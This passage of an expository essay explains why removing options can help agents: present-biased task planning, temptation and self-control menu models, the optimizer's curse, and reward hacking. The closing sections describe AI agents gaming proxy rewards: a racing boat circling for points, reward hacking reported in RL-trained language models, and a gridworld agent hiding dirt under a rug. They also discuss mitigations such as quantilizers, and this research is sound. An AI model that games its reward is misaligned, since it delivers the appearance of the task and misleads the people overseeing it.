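On the first day, the cost of the even plan looks like 3 × 6 + 40 = 58, so he starts the course. On the second day, the even plan looks like 60 and the slower plan looks like 54, so he switches to the slower plan. On the third day, he switches again, to a plan that leaves a cost of 21 for the last day. When the last day comes, that cost looks like 3 × 21 = 63, and he drops out.

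Bob's teacher can get him through the course by removing the third plan and leaving the other two. He would then follow the slower plan. If the slower plan were the only one, he would never begin, because on the first day its effort looks like 60. If the even plan were the only one, he would begin and give up on the second day. The even plan has to stay available so that he begins, believing he will follow it. A sophisticated Bob would know he wouldn't follow it and would refuse the course whichever plans the teacher removed, even though passing is worth 11 more than the effort of the slower plan.

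Kleinberg and Oren compare such cases to someone who takes up the violin wrongly believing she will work hard enough to become a concert violinist, but who still benefits greatly from playing at a lower level. They acknowledge that a designer could use the same structure to deceive people.

A motivating subgraph is a set of nodes and edges that gets the agent to the goal. Tang and colleagues proved that finding one for a naive agent is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They also showed that it is NP-hard to motivate the agent with the smallest possible total of rewards along the way. Fomin and Strømme showed that finding a motivating subgraph remains NP-complete even if the subgraph may contain only one node where the agent has a choice.

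The difficulty comes from the false plan, which has to be attractive enough to get the agent started but not so attractive that he follows it. Fomin and Strømme use this to encode the well-known hard problem of deciding whether some numbers in a set add up to a given total. For the numbers 3, 6 and 7 and the total 10, they build a task in which the false plan has one stage for each number. At each stage, the designer can leave either a step that takes effort in proportion to the number or a way round it that takes no effort. The false plan works only if the numbers for the steps left in add up to exactly 10, so the designer has to find 3 and 7.

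This is easy with three numbers, and the encoding becomes hard only when the costs are extremely large or precise. If the costs are whole numbers of moderate size and the agent will have only a few choices, Fomin and Strømme's algorithm finds a motivating subgraph in reasonable time. Finding a single motivating path, if one exists, is even faster and takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

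A teacher may also want the student to do one particular piece of work on the way. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2024), in *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?*, asked whether deleting at most k edges can achieve this. Trying every combination always works, but there are already about 75 million ways to delete five edges from 100. They proved that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm avoids this kind of growth in k for all graphs, even when only one piece of work is required. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, also allowed the teacher to add edges and looked for the smallest number of changes. The problem is NP-hard even for graphs that are almost trees, but their algorithm is efficient on such graphs if the routes to the goal have only a few different total costs.

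For sophisticated agents, the corresponding problem is easy. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if any motivating subgraph exists, some single path is also motivating. A sophisticated agent already judges each step by the route she will really follow, so removing the other routes does not make her less willing to continue. To find the path, we work backwards from the goal. At each node, we discard the edges that would seem too costly to her, given the reward, and keep the remaining edge that leads to the lowest total cost.

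Deleting edges can also work where offering a larger reward fails. Suppose b is 2 and a sophisticated agent must take a first step costing 3. She can then finish directly at a cost of 3, or take a free detour and finish at a cost of 5. If the reward is 9, she knows she would give up after the detour, because the last step would look like 10. She therefore expects to finish directly, so the whole task looks like 2 × 3 + 3 = 9 and she starts. If the reward rises to 10, she would be willing to finish after the detour. She would later choose that route, because it would look like 5 and finishing directly would look like 6. The whole task now looks like 2 × 3 + 5 = 11, so she refuses to start. Without the detour, she would accept the task for any reward of 9 or more.

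## Temptations that cost something even when resisted

Deleting an edge from a task helps only if it changes what the agent does at some point. Yet the dieter in the opening section, who orders salad whether or not a restaurant also serves burgers, prefers one without them. To explain this, economists look at which menus people choose as well as what they choose from those menus.

### What a choice of menu reveals

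Suppose a person chooses her lunch menu in the morning. It can contain only a salad, only a burger, or both, and she prefers the salad-only menu to the burger-only menu. If she cares only about what she eats and knows she will want the salad, she values the menu with both exactly as much as the salad-only menu. If she values them differently, either she cares about something besides what she eats or she isn't sure she will want the salad. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011) point out in *Temptation* that someone who enjoys high-calorie meals and someone who struggles to avoid them may order the same lunch, but only the person who struggles will avoid restaurants that serve such meals.

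A person may also prefer the menu with both options to either option alone. Kreps studied this preference for flexibility. It fits someone who is uncertain about her future tastes, including moods and appetites that nobody else can see. She will pay for an extra option only if she would sometimes choose it.

*Temptation and Self Control* (Dean, 2022) describes an experiment by Dean and McNeill that tested this with 124 people who did sums for money. One contract paid 20 cents for at least 20 sums and nothing extra for doing more. Another paid 40 cents for at least 50 sums and nothing for fewer. A flexible contract offered both deals. About 35% of the subjects preferred flexibility and only 6% preferred commitment. Under the flexible contract, 37% of those who strictly preferred it to the 50-sum contract did the smaller amount of work, compared with 9% of the others. The main temptation was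 to do less arithmetic for less pay, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people respond to stronger temptations.

### Set betweenness and the cost of self-control

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, developed a theory for people who would rather have the smaller menu. Its main axiom is set betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the menu that combines them, A ∪ B, lies between the two:

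A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B,

where ≽ means "is at least as good as".

The axiom follows from two assumptions about temptation. An option she does not choose cannot help her, and only the most tempting option on a menu can hurt her. Suppose she would choose something in A from the combined menu, and the most tempting option is in B. The combined menu is then no better than A, because it adds a temptation. It is also no worse than B, which contains the same temptation but lacks the option she chose.

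Gul and Pesendorfer combine set betweenness with three standard axioms. Her ranking of menus must be complete and consistent, it must not jump when menus change slightly, and mixing two menus with the same third menu must not reverse their order. They prove that a ranking satisfies all four axioms exactly when the following formula represents it:

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over the options on menu A.

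The commitment utility u(x) is the value of an option when it is the only one on the menu. The temptation utility v(x) measures how strongly the option attracts her when the time comes to choose. She chooses the option with the highest sum of the two, which is a compromise between what she wants in the morning and what she craves at lunch. The last term subtracts the temptation utility of the most tempting option, whether or not she chooses it. If she chooses x, the menu is therefore worth

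u(x) − [max v(y) − v(x)].

The part in brackets is the self-control cost. It is zero if she chooses the most tempting option and positive if she resists it.

Let the salad have u = 10 and v = 0, and the burger u = 4 and v = 5.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Worth of the menu | She eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 10 | 0 | 10 | Salad |
| Salad and burger | 10 | 5 | 5 | Salad |
| Burger | 9 | 5 | 4 | Burger |

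When both are available, the salad scores 10 and the burger scores 9, so she eats the salad. Removing the burger still makes her better off by 5, which is her entire self-control cost.

If the burger's temptation utility rises to 8, its score rises to 12 and she chooses it. The menu with both is now worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as the burger alone. She no longer makes any effort to resist, but the burger is worth 6 less to her than the salad, so removing it gains her 6. The next table shows how the gain depends on the burger's temptation utility.

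| v of the burger | She eats | Worth of the menu with both | Gain from removing the burger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Salad | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | Salad | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | Salad | 5 | 5 |
| 5.9 | Salad | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 8 | Burger | 4 | 6 |
| 20 | Burger | 4 | 6 |

A temptation that she barely resists does almost as much harm as one that she gives in to. Someone who saw only what she ate for lunch would conclude that the burger did no harm until its temptation utility passed 6. The gain from removing the burger stops growing at that point, because beyond it she gives in and no longer makes an effort to resist.

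The formula also makes self-control simpler than it may be in real people. Dean notes that, under the formula, someone who can resist a burger when the alternative is fish, and resist fish when the alternative is salad, must be able to resist a burger when the alternative is salad. It also cannot describe two people who have the same long-run preferences and feel the same temptations but differ in willpower.

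### Telling self-control from a change of mind

In Strotz's account, the later self has different preferences, and in a single choice an option it would reject does no harm. Gul and Pesendorfer obtain this account as a limiting case. As the differences in v grow relative to those in u, resisting becomes so hard that she always takes the most tempting option, and u only breaks ties. She eats the burger even when its temptation utility is 5. The menu with both is therefore worth 4 to her, and removing the burger gains 6.

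The two accounts therefore predict different rankings. Strotz's agent ranks the salad-only menu first and the other two equally, since she expects to eat the burger from either. An agent who can resist the burger with effort ranks the menu with both dishes strictly between the salad-only and burger-only menus. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that she exercises self-control on a menu exactly when she would prefer some smaller menu from which she would make the same choice. So to identify self-control, we need to see her give something up to remove the burger, and then eat the salad when the burger stays.

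The ranking of menus doesn't by itself show whether someone expects to resist temptation or sometimes give in. Dean describes a Strotz agent who doesn't know whether she will be tempted. In our example, if she expects to eat the burger with probability 5/6, she values the menu with both dishes at 10/6 + 4 × 5/6 = 5. Someone who always eats the salad, at a self-control cost of 5, gives that menu the same value. To distinguish them, we have to ask how often they expect to give in, or watch what they do.

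An experiment on generosity by Dana, Cain and Dawes comes close to the required evidence. In Lipman and Pesendorfer's account, 40 people could either divide $10 with a stranger or take $9, in which case the stranger would receive nothing and never hear about it. Eleven took the $9. Two of them had intended to keep the full $10, so they gave up a dollar to avoid a choice they expected to make selfishly. The temptation here was to be generous, and resisting it meant feeling ashamed.

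### An experiment with a tempting story

In 2011, Lipman and Pesendorfer knew of no empirical study that had set out to document self-control in this sense. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, designed one and ran it with 120 people at New York University. Each subject wrote about a strange event in their own life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The subjects then had to watch a four-digit number that changed every second. They were prompted for the latest number at five unpredictable moments and earned $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who read the winning story during the task was paid for only four of the prompts.

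Before the task began, subjects ranked three menus. One removed access to the story, one guaranteed it, and one let them decide during the task. Each subject had a 50% chance of receiving the menu with a choice regardless of their ranking. Otherwise, subjects with a strict ranking received their first, second or third menu with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Someone who ranked the menu with a choice second therefore had a 65% chance of receiving it. Toussaert could then observe what people did when they had wanted to bind themselves but couldn't.

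She also asked subjects how much money (up to 50 cents) or extra time on the task (up to ten minutes) they would give up to replace a menu with one they ranked higher. If a subject would give up nothing, she treated the two menus as equally good. The following table shows the shares before and after this correction.

| Ranking of the menus, best first | What it suggests | Ranking alone | After correction |
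|---|---|---|---|
| No story, choice, story | A temptation she expects to resist | 35.8% | 23.3% |
| Choice, no story, story | A wish for flexibility | 20.8% | 10.8% |
| Choice, story, no story | A wish for flexibility | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| No story and choice equal, then story | No temptation | 9.2% | 30.0% |
| No story, story, choice | Guilt, or a dislike of choosing | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| Story, choice, no story | A temptation to skip the story | 4.2% | 4.2% |
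| All other rankings | | 15.8% | 17.5% |

Strotz's account predicts that someone who is sure she will give in will rank the menu without the story first and the other two equal. Only 2.5% of subjects initially ranked them this way. Of the 43 people in the top row, only one guessed that somebody with the same ranking would read the story, and only one of them read it when given the choice, compared with over 20% of the other subjects. A Strotz agent who was unsure whether she would give in would have expected to do so more often. Toussaert also found that subjects did worse on the task when they had a choice, which suggests that resisting took some of their attention.

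The stakes in the experiment were small. People in the top row would pay 14 cents on average to avoid the choice, and 42% of them would pay nothing. Most people could also resist the story quite easily, so finding few Strotz agents here does not show that they are rare among smokers or people in debt. A later experiment, *Information and Temptation* (2023), tested a different kind of curiosity. Participants could find out whether their earlier decision to claim a bonus had reduced a donation to charity, although the answer was of no practical use to them. Almost half ranked the menus as if tempted by information they did not want, and only a small share of this group made inconsistent choices.

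If resisting temptation takes effort, a ban on smoking in public places can help even former smokers who would not have smoked without it. Toussaert argues that estimates based on failed attempts to quit miss this benefit. A tax does little for people who already resist, because it is meant to change what people consume.

### Flexibility and several temptations at once

Roughly a third of Toussaert's subjects ranked the menu with a choice first, which set betweenness does not allow. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, present a simplified version of a framework from 2001 that covers both motives. The value of a menu A is

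V(A) = Σ max wᵢ(x) − Σ max vⱼ(y),

where x and y again range over the options on A. Each wᵢ is a set of tastes by which she may later choose, so a larger menu can only increase the first sum. Each vⱼ is a temptation, so a larger menu can only increase the amount that she subtracts. Without the second sum, we have Kreps's case. With one term of each kind, and with w equal to u + v, we have Gul and Pesendorfer's formula.

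In the opening section, a menu with both cocoa and lemonade was worth 10 on average, against 6 for either drink alone. Now add a milkshake that is worth 4 in any weather and has a temptation utility of 5, while the other two drinks do not tempt her. The value of the menu falls from 10 to 5, although she would never choose the milkshake from it. She therefore wants more of one kind of option and less of another. (Choices between menus cannot reveal how likely she thinks each kind of day is, because doubling a probability has the same effect as doubling the utilities that go with it.)

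In their 2009 paper, Dekel and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the most tempting option matters. They consider a dieter who wants to eat broccoli but may crave something salty or sweet. Broccoli has a commitment utility of 3, and crisps and cake each have 0. A craving for salt gives crisps a temptation utility of 6, broccoli 2 and cake 0. A craving for sugar gives cake 6, broccoli 2 and crisps 0. In one case, the dieter will have one of the two cravings, each equally likely. In the other, the dieter will have both at once.

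| Menu | One craving, not known in advance | Both cravings at once |
|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 3 | 3 |
| Broccoli and one snack | 1.5 | −1 |
| Broccoli and both snacks | 0 | −5 |

If she will have only one craving, a menu with one snack tempts her half the time, and she gives in when it does. With both snacks on the menu, she always gives in. If she will have both cravings at once, she eats the broccoli from every menu, but her self-control cost is 4 with one snack and 8 with two. In both cases, having both snacks on the menu is worse than having either one alone, which set betweenness rules out. Removing one snack can therefore help even if the other has to stay.

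Uncertainty can also make a mild temptation useful. In another example from Dekel and colleagues, broccoli has a commitment utility of 6, low-fat frozen yogurt 4 and ice cream 0, and their temptation utilities are 0, 6 and 8. The dieter has an even chance of feeling no temptation. A menu of broccoli and ice cream is worth 3 to her, and adding yogurt raises it to 4, because she will eat yogurt instead of ice cream when she is tempted. (Dekel and colleagues give 5 for the menu with all three, but their formula yields 4, and the ranking is the same.) Removing the ice cream from that menu would raise its value to 5. Removing only the yogurt, because it tempts her away from broccoli, would lower the value from 4 to 3.

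### When the menu itself is tempting

All these models imply that people who foresee temptation should want to restrict their menus. *Commitment and Self-Control* (Noor, 2005) collects evidence that many don't. Alcoholics often say they want treatment with disulfiram, a drug that makes them ill if they drink, and then fail to take it. Contributions to individual retirement accounts in the United States fell by 62% after a 1986 reform removed the tax benefits for people with higher incomes. The penalties for early withdrawal had not changed, so the accounts were just as useful for commitment as before.

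In Noor's explanation, a menu can itself be tempting because of what is on it. A smoker deciding today whether to give up tomorrow's cigarettes may already feel drawn to the menu that includes them. Committing then requires self-control, and he may not have enough.

In the lunch example, suppose she chooses the menu at breakfast, the burger's temptation utility is 8, and at breakfast she feels a fraction γ of the temptation she will feel at lunch. Ignoring ordinary discounting, the salad menu scores 10 and the menu with both scores 4 + 8γ, so she removes the burger only if γ is below 0.75. Even then, resisting the larger menu at breakfast lowers her utility by 8γ. If γ is 0.5, she gains 2 from removing the burger, instead of the 6 she would gain if she felt no temptation at breakfast.

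If a burger's temptation utility is 5, the larger menu scores 5 + 5γ, which is less than 10 for any γ below 1. She would therefore always remove a burger she could resist at lunch, but might keep one she couldn't. This may explain why addicts often avoid treatments that would bind them.

Gul and Pesendorfer's model provides an answer to this objection. As Noor explains, the person in their model chooses a menu in an initial period, before she feels any temptation, so her ranking of menus reflects her calm judgement. Noor's model has the same initial period, but Noor calls it hypothetical and holds that every choice we can observe comes later, when she may already be tempted. This answer therefore supports the formula as an account of what she would want in a calm moment, but it does not explain why people turn down an offer they receive in an ordinary week.

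Whether she removes the burger should then depend on how early she chooses. If γ is 0.8, the menu with both scores 10.4 at breakfast and she keeps the burger. If she could choose one period earlier, she would feel only 0.8² = 0.64 of the temptation, that menu would score 9.12, and she would remove the burger. Toussaert's subjects ranked their menus shortly before the task, after hearing about the story, and over a third still ranked the menu without the story strictly first and the guaranteed story last. The larger menu was evidently not tempting enough to stop them, although a story is a much weaker temptation than a drug.

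People may also turn down commitment because they like to believe that they will behave well. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe a model by Kopylov that adds a term κ · max u(x) to Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. If κ is positive, she values having the salad on the menu even though she will eat the burger. When the burger's temptation utility is 8, a κ of 1 reduces the most she would pay for a salad-only menu from 6 to 3. Lipman and Pesendorfer connect this with Della Vigna and Malmendier's study of American health clubs. Members with a $70 monthly contract went about four times a month and paid roughly $17 a visit, when they could have paid $10 each time. Offering the salad-only menu earlier would not help someone who deceives herself in this way, because Kopylov's formula does not depend on how long before lunch she chooses the menu.

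## Choosing by a faulty measure: estimation error and reward hacking

In the cases so far, later selves have gone wrong because they wanted something different from the present self, if only for a moment. A later self that shares all of the present self's values and feels no temptation can still do better with fewer options if it cannot observe what its options are worth and has to rely on a measure that is sometimes wrong.

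### Picking the highest estimate

Suppose one option on a menu is worth 1, and the later self knows this exactly. The other N options are all worth 0, but the later self sees only an estimate of each one's value. The errors in these estimates are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, so an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The later self picks the option with the highest estimate.

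It picks the safe option only if all N estimates fall below 1. Each estimate falls below 1 with probability 0.841, so all of them do with probability 0.841ᴺ. The average true value of its pick is also 0.841ᴺ, because the safe option is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing.

| Other options on the menu | Average true value of its pick | Average estimate of its pick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
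| 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.59 |

Each extra option makes the later self worse off and more optimistic. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of ten usually has a large positive error. Removing five of the ten options raises the average value from 0.18 to 0.42, and removing all ten raises it to 1.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If a decision maker takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate. The wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are all truly worth 0 and whose estimates have standard normal errors. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

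In that example the decision maker can expect disappointment but no loss, because all three options are worth the same. A wrong choice causes a loss only if the true values differ. Smith and Winkler published corrected results for that case in 2007. At a separation of 1 between the true values, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as in the original article, and the decision maker finds the best option 73% of the time. At a separation of 3, the average disappointment falls to 0.07 and the decision maker finds the best option 98% of the time.

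### When more options still help

Disappointment alone is no reason to remove options. Suppose the options' true values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and each estimate has a standard normal error. Half of the variance in the estimates then comes from differences in true value, so an option is worth, on average, half its estimate.

| Options on the menu | Average estimate of the pick | Average true value of the pick |
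|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

The later self gets only half of what it expects, but it still gains from every option we add. The same discount applies to all the estimates, so discounting them would not change which one is highest.

In the example with the safe option, the later self should not discount the exact estimate, but should ignore the others because they contain no information. Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The decision maker starts from what she knows about options of this kind and moves towards the new estimate only as far as its accuracy justifies. If she does this correctly, extra options cannot harm her on average, because the proof in the opening section still holds when we replace the known value of each option with its expected value given the evidence.

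To combine the two examples, suppose the safe option is worth exactly 1, while the true values of the risky options and the errors in their estimates both vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The correct discount for a risky option is again one half, so its estimate has to exceed 2 before it has a higher expected value than the safe option.

| Risky options | Value if it takes estimates at face value | Value if it discounts them correctly |
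|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.21 |

A single risky option slightly harms a later self that takes estimates at face value, but ten such options help it because at least one is likely to be really good. Removing options is therefore a crude substitute for discounting noisy estimates. It helps when the later self will not discount them and the noisy options are rarely much better than the safe one.

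*Valuing Winners* (2026) studies how to correct the estimated effects of the winning option in randomised experiments, and shows that the best correction depends on the decision maker's aim. If she wants to forecast how well the winner will do, she has to allow for the winner's curse. If she only wants to lose as little as possible by her choice, the analysis supports earlier results that picking the option with the highest uncorrected estimate is, in large samples, the best protection against the worst case.

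### From noisy estimates to proxies

Random errors shrink as the later self collects more data, but more data does not help if a proxy is wrong in the same direction every time. An agent that searches thoroughly will find the options that the proxy overrates. Reward hacking means scoring higher on the proxy while doing worse by the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting bonus points instead of following the course.

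Most of the formal work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Its options are policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation. Suppose the agent has four policies to choose from.

| Policy | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 9 | −1 |
| D | 10 | 0 |

The agent takes whichever available policy has the highest proxy score, with the following results.

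| Policies removed | Agent takes | True value |
|---|---|---|
| None | D | 0 |
| C | D | 0 |
| D | C | −1 |
| C and D | B | 3 |
| B, C and D | A | 2 |

A restriction helps exactly when the proxy-best policy on the smaller menu has a higher true value than the proxy-best policy on the full menu. Removing only C does not help, and removing only D makes the outcome worse, as a partial restriction did in the saving example.

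An agent that improves gradually might pass through A, B, C and D. Its proxy score would rise all the way, while its true value would rise from 2 to 3 and then drop to −1. Anyone who checked the proxy early would have found it reliable. Skalse and colleagues describe two studies, from 2018 and 2022, in which the proxy and true rewards rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. In the 2022 study, Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

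### Which menus make a proxy safe

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable on a given menu of policies if the two rank any pair of those policies in opposite orders. On an unhackable menu, switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true value, although the proxy may score two policies equally when one is better.

In the table of four policies, B and D are one such pair. A menu with only A and B is unhackable, and so is a menu with only C and D, because both measures rank D above C. An unhackable menu can still be bad, because the definition rules out reversals but does not require the menu to contain a good policy.

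Their example of a cleaning robot shows how easily a reasonable proxy fails. The robot can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much.

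Restricting the menu can repair this second proxy. Suppose the robot must clean at least two rooms, which removes four of its eight policies. The only remaining policy that skips the attic is worth 2, and the other three are worth at least as much, so the robot can't do worse than 2. The proxy also no longer reverses any pair.

Restrictions of this kind work because they leave only a few policies, but an agent that can randomise has many more. Suppose an agent acts once and has three actions with true values of 3, 2 and 0 and proxy values of 3, 0 and 0. If the agent must pick a single action, the proxy never ranks a worse action above a better one, though it gives the last two the same score. If the agent can also toss a coin between the first and last actions, that policy has an expected value of 1.5 on both measures. The middle action is truly worth 2 but scores 0 on the proxy, so the proxy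 ranks the coin toss higher even though it is the worse policy.

Skalse and colleagues' first theorem applies to any menu that contains an open set of policies, meaning some policy together with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in the probabilities of choosing each action. They prove that a proxy is unhackable on such a menu only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two measures gives every policy the same value.

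The reason is geometric. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The value of the policy under a reward function R is

J = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

A policy's value is linear in its visit counts F, so each reward function defines a direction in which value rises fastest. If these directions differ for two reward functions, some small change to the visit counts raises one value and lowers the other, and an open set of policies allows that change.

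Two natural ways to restrict the menu are to keep only policies whose proxy score is close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. The theorem still applies in both cases, because each menu still contains open sets. In the three-action example, banning all randomising made the proxy safe, but allowing even a little would not have.

The second theorem is more encouraging for finite menus. Whatever the true reward, some unhackable proxy ranks the policies differently without treating them all as equal. As first published, the theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. The simplest exception is a menu of two policies, one better than the other. A proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse them or treat them as equal. The same three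 cases are the only ones on a longer menu whose visit counts lie on a line, because a single number decides the order of all the policies. The correction is minor, since few real menus have this form.

The theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and a designer may well be using a different one. Skalse and colleagues also admit that their definition is strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even if the agent would never discover the policy with the low proxy score and high true value. They conclude that designers must limit the set of policies, limit the optimisation, or use methods that do not optimise a reward to prevent reward hacking in practice.

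*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the first theorem to agents with the right reward and a faulty model of how the world responds to their actions. Here the useful restriction is on how far ahead the agent plans. Let δ be the most by which the model and the world can disagree about the probability of any outcome of a single action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The model and the world cannot both rank a pair of policies in opposite orders by more than ε if the agent's effective planning horizon is at most

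H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the agent can safely plan 11 steps ahead. To plan 101 steps ahead with the same guarantee, it needs a model a hundred times as accurate.

### Limiting how hard the agent searches

Best-of-n selection is a common way to improve language models' answers. The model generates n answers to a question, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. In effect, n is the length of a menu that the language model fills at random.

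Suppose that 76% of the answers it generates are plain and worth 0.2, and 20% are good and worth 0.5. The reward model scores all of these correctly. The other 4% are faulty and worth nothing, but the reward model scores them just above 0.5. The user receives a faulty answer whenever at least one of the n answers is faulty, a good one if there are good ones and no faulty ones, and a plain one otherwise. The average true value is therefore

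0.5 · 0.96ⁿ − 0.3 · 0.76ⁿ.

| n | Average proxy score | Chance of a faulty answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

A longer menu helps the user up to six answers, because it is more likely to include a good answer. Beyond six, the chance of including a faulty answer matters more. With 25 answers, the user does worse than with no selection.

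*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) reports a general result by Huang and colleagues on how large the regret of best-of-n can be. Regret is the average true reward of some better way of answering, minus that of the method in use. If e is the reward model's root-mean-square error over the answers that the language model generates (0.1 in our example), the regret of best-of-n can be at least of order √n · e, ignoring logarithmic factors.

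The square root comes from rare, large errors. A fault that affects one answer in n and inflates its score by √n · e adds only e² to the mean squared error, however large n is. Best-of-n draws at least one such answer about 63% of the time, and if the inflated score is enough to win, the regret is of order √n · e. The regret can't be much larger, because best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as before, which limits the average error of the selected answer to at most √n · e. The regret also stops growing once it reaches the largest possible true reward. Meanwhile, results measured by the proxy only improve as n grows. Jain and colleagues note that the selected answer scores at least as well on the proxy as a single random one with probability n/(n + 1).

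Their own method adds random noise to the scores before picking the highest. They introduced the noise to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model, but it also softens the selection. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the noise has scale t, the average error of the selected answer approaches e²/t as n grows, whereas with plain best-of-n it grows without limit. A larger t also discards more of the reward model's accurate information. In tests with four reward models and two language models on mathematics and general knowledge questions, plain best-of-n got worse beyond a certain n, but the softened versions did not.

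A quantilizer limits the search in another way. Taylor proposed it in 2016, and Skalse and colleagues list it among the alternatives to optimising a reward. It starts from a base distribution, such as the answers a language model normally generates. It ranks the answers by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one at random, weighted by the base probabilities.

Drawing only from the top fraction multiplies the probability of each answer in it by 1/q and reduces all other probabilities to zero. For any cost that is never negative, this implies

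expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under the base distribution.

The bound holds no matter how bad the proxy is, even for harms that nobody thought to measure. In the example above, a quantilizer gives the following results.

| q | Chance of a faulty answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
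| 0.04 | 1 | 0 |

At its best setting, the quantilizer beats best-of-n with any number of answers, because it doesn't favour a faulty answer over a good one once both are in the top fraction. But someone has to choose q without seeing the true values, and a q that is too small is as harmful as an n that is too large. The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If the base does something disastrous once in a thousand times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do it once in ten. An agent that quantilizes each step separately can multiply the probability of a bad sequence by 1/q at every step, so with q = 0.5 and ten steps, the factor can reach 1,024.

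The safe amount of search also depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an independent error, and an option scores 10. If both parts follow a standard normal distribution, the most likely explanation is that each contributes 5, so a high score is good evidence of a high value. Suppose instead that the true value is still normal but the error has a heavy tail, exceeding x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. An error above 10 then has a probability of one in a thousand, while a true value above 5 has a probability of about three in ten million. Almost every score of 10 therefore comes from a large error, and the option is about as good as one picked at random.

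With normal errors, more search always helps in this model, although the pick's true value rises less than its score. With the heavy tail, the true value first rises with n, then falls back towards the average of a random draw. It falls below that average only if large errors tend to go with poor options, as they did with the faulty answers. Jain and colleagues' finite limit of e²/t does not apply here, because it requires extreme errors to be as rare as under a normal distribution. The quantilizer's cost bound still holds because it assumes nothing about the errors.

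### Experiments with restricted learning agents

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care. Papers from 2024 and 2025 have since reported it in large language models trained with reinforcement learning. Experiments on preventing it mostly use much smaller agents, because the experimenter can then measure the true reward.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained an agent to clean a simulated room of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The agent can carry dirt to a bin, one unit at a time, or throw a rug over it. The proxy is the number of squares that look clean, up to a maximum of 24, and the true reward is the number of deliveries to the bin. Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered the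 dirt averaged a proxy score of 24.0 and a true reward of 0. The one that carried it to the bin averaged only slightly less on the proxy, at 23.9, but had a true reward of 3.6.

An agent that learned from the proxy alone ended with a proxy score of 23 and a true reward of 0. Osei then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for covering dirt or for still carrying some at the end. This agent also scored 23, but it never used the rug and delivered two of the four units. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half the data in each of its learning steps came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Both agents also trained and ran on a single layout.

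For this room, we can also work out what removing the rug altogether would achieve. Osei shows that the gain in the proxy score always equals the number of deliveries, plus the number of units under rugs, plus any unit the agent is still carrying at the end. Without the rug, only the last of these can separate the proxy from the true reward, and it is never more than 1. The agent would therefore deliver at least as many units as its proxy gain minus one, whatever it had learned. Osei points out that a hard limit on such behaviour would give a guarantee of this kind, but tested only the penalty. (The figures in the check of this equation do not fit together. Both agents reached 23 on the same layout, but Osei gives their gains as 2 and 3.)

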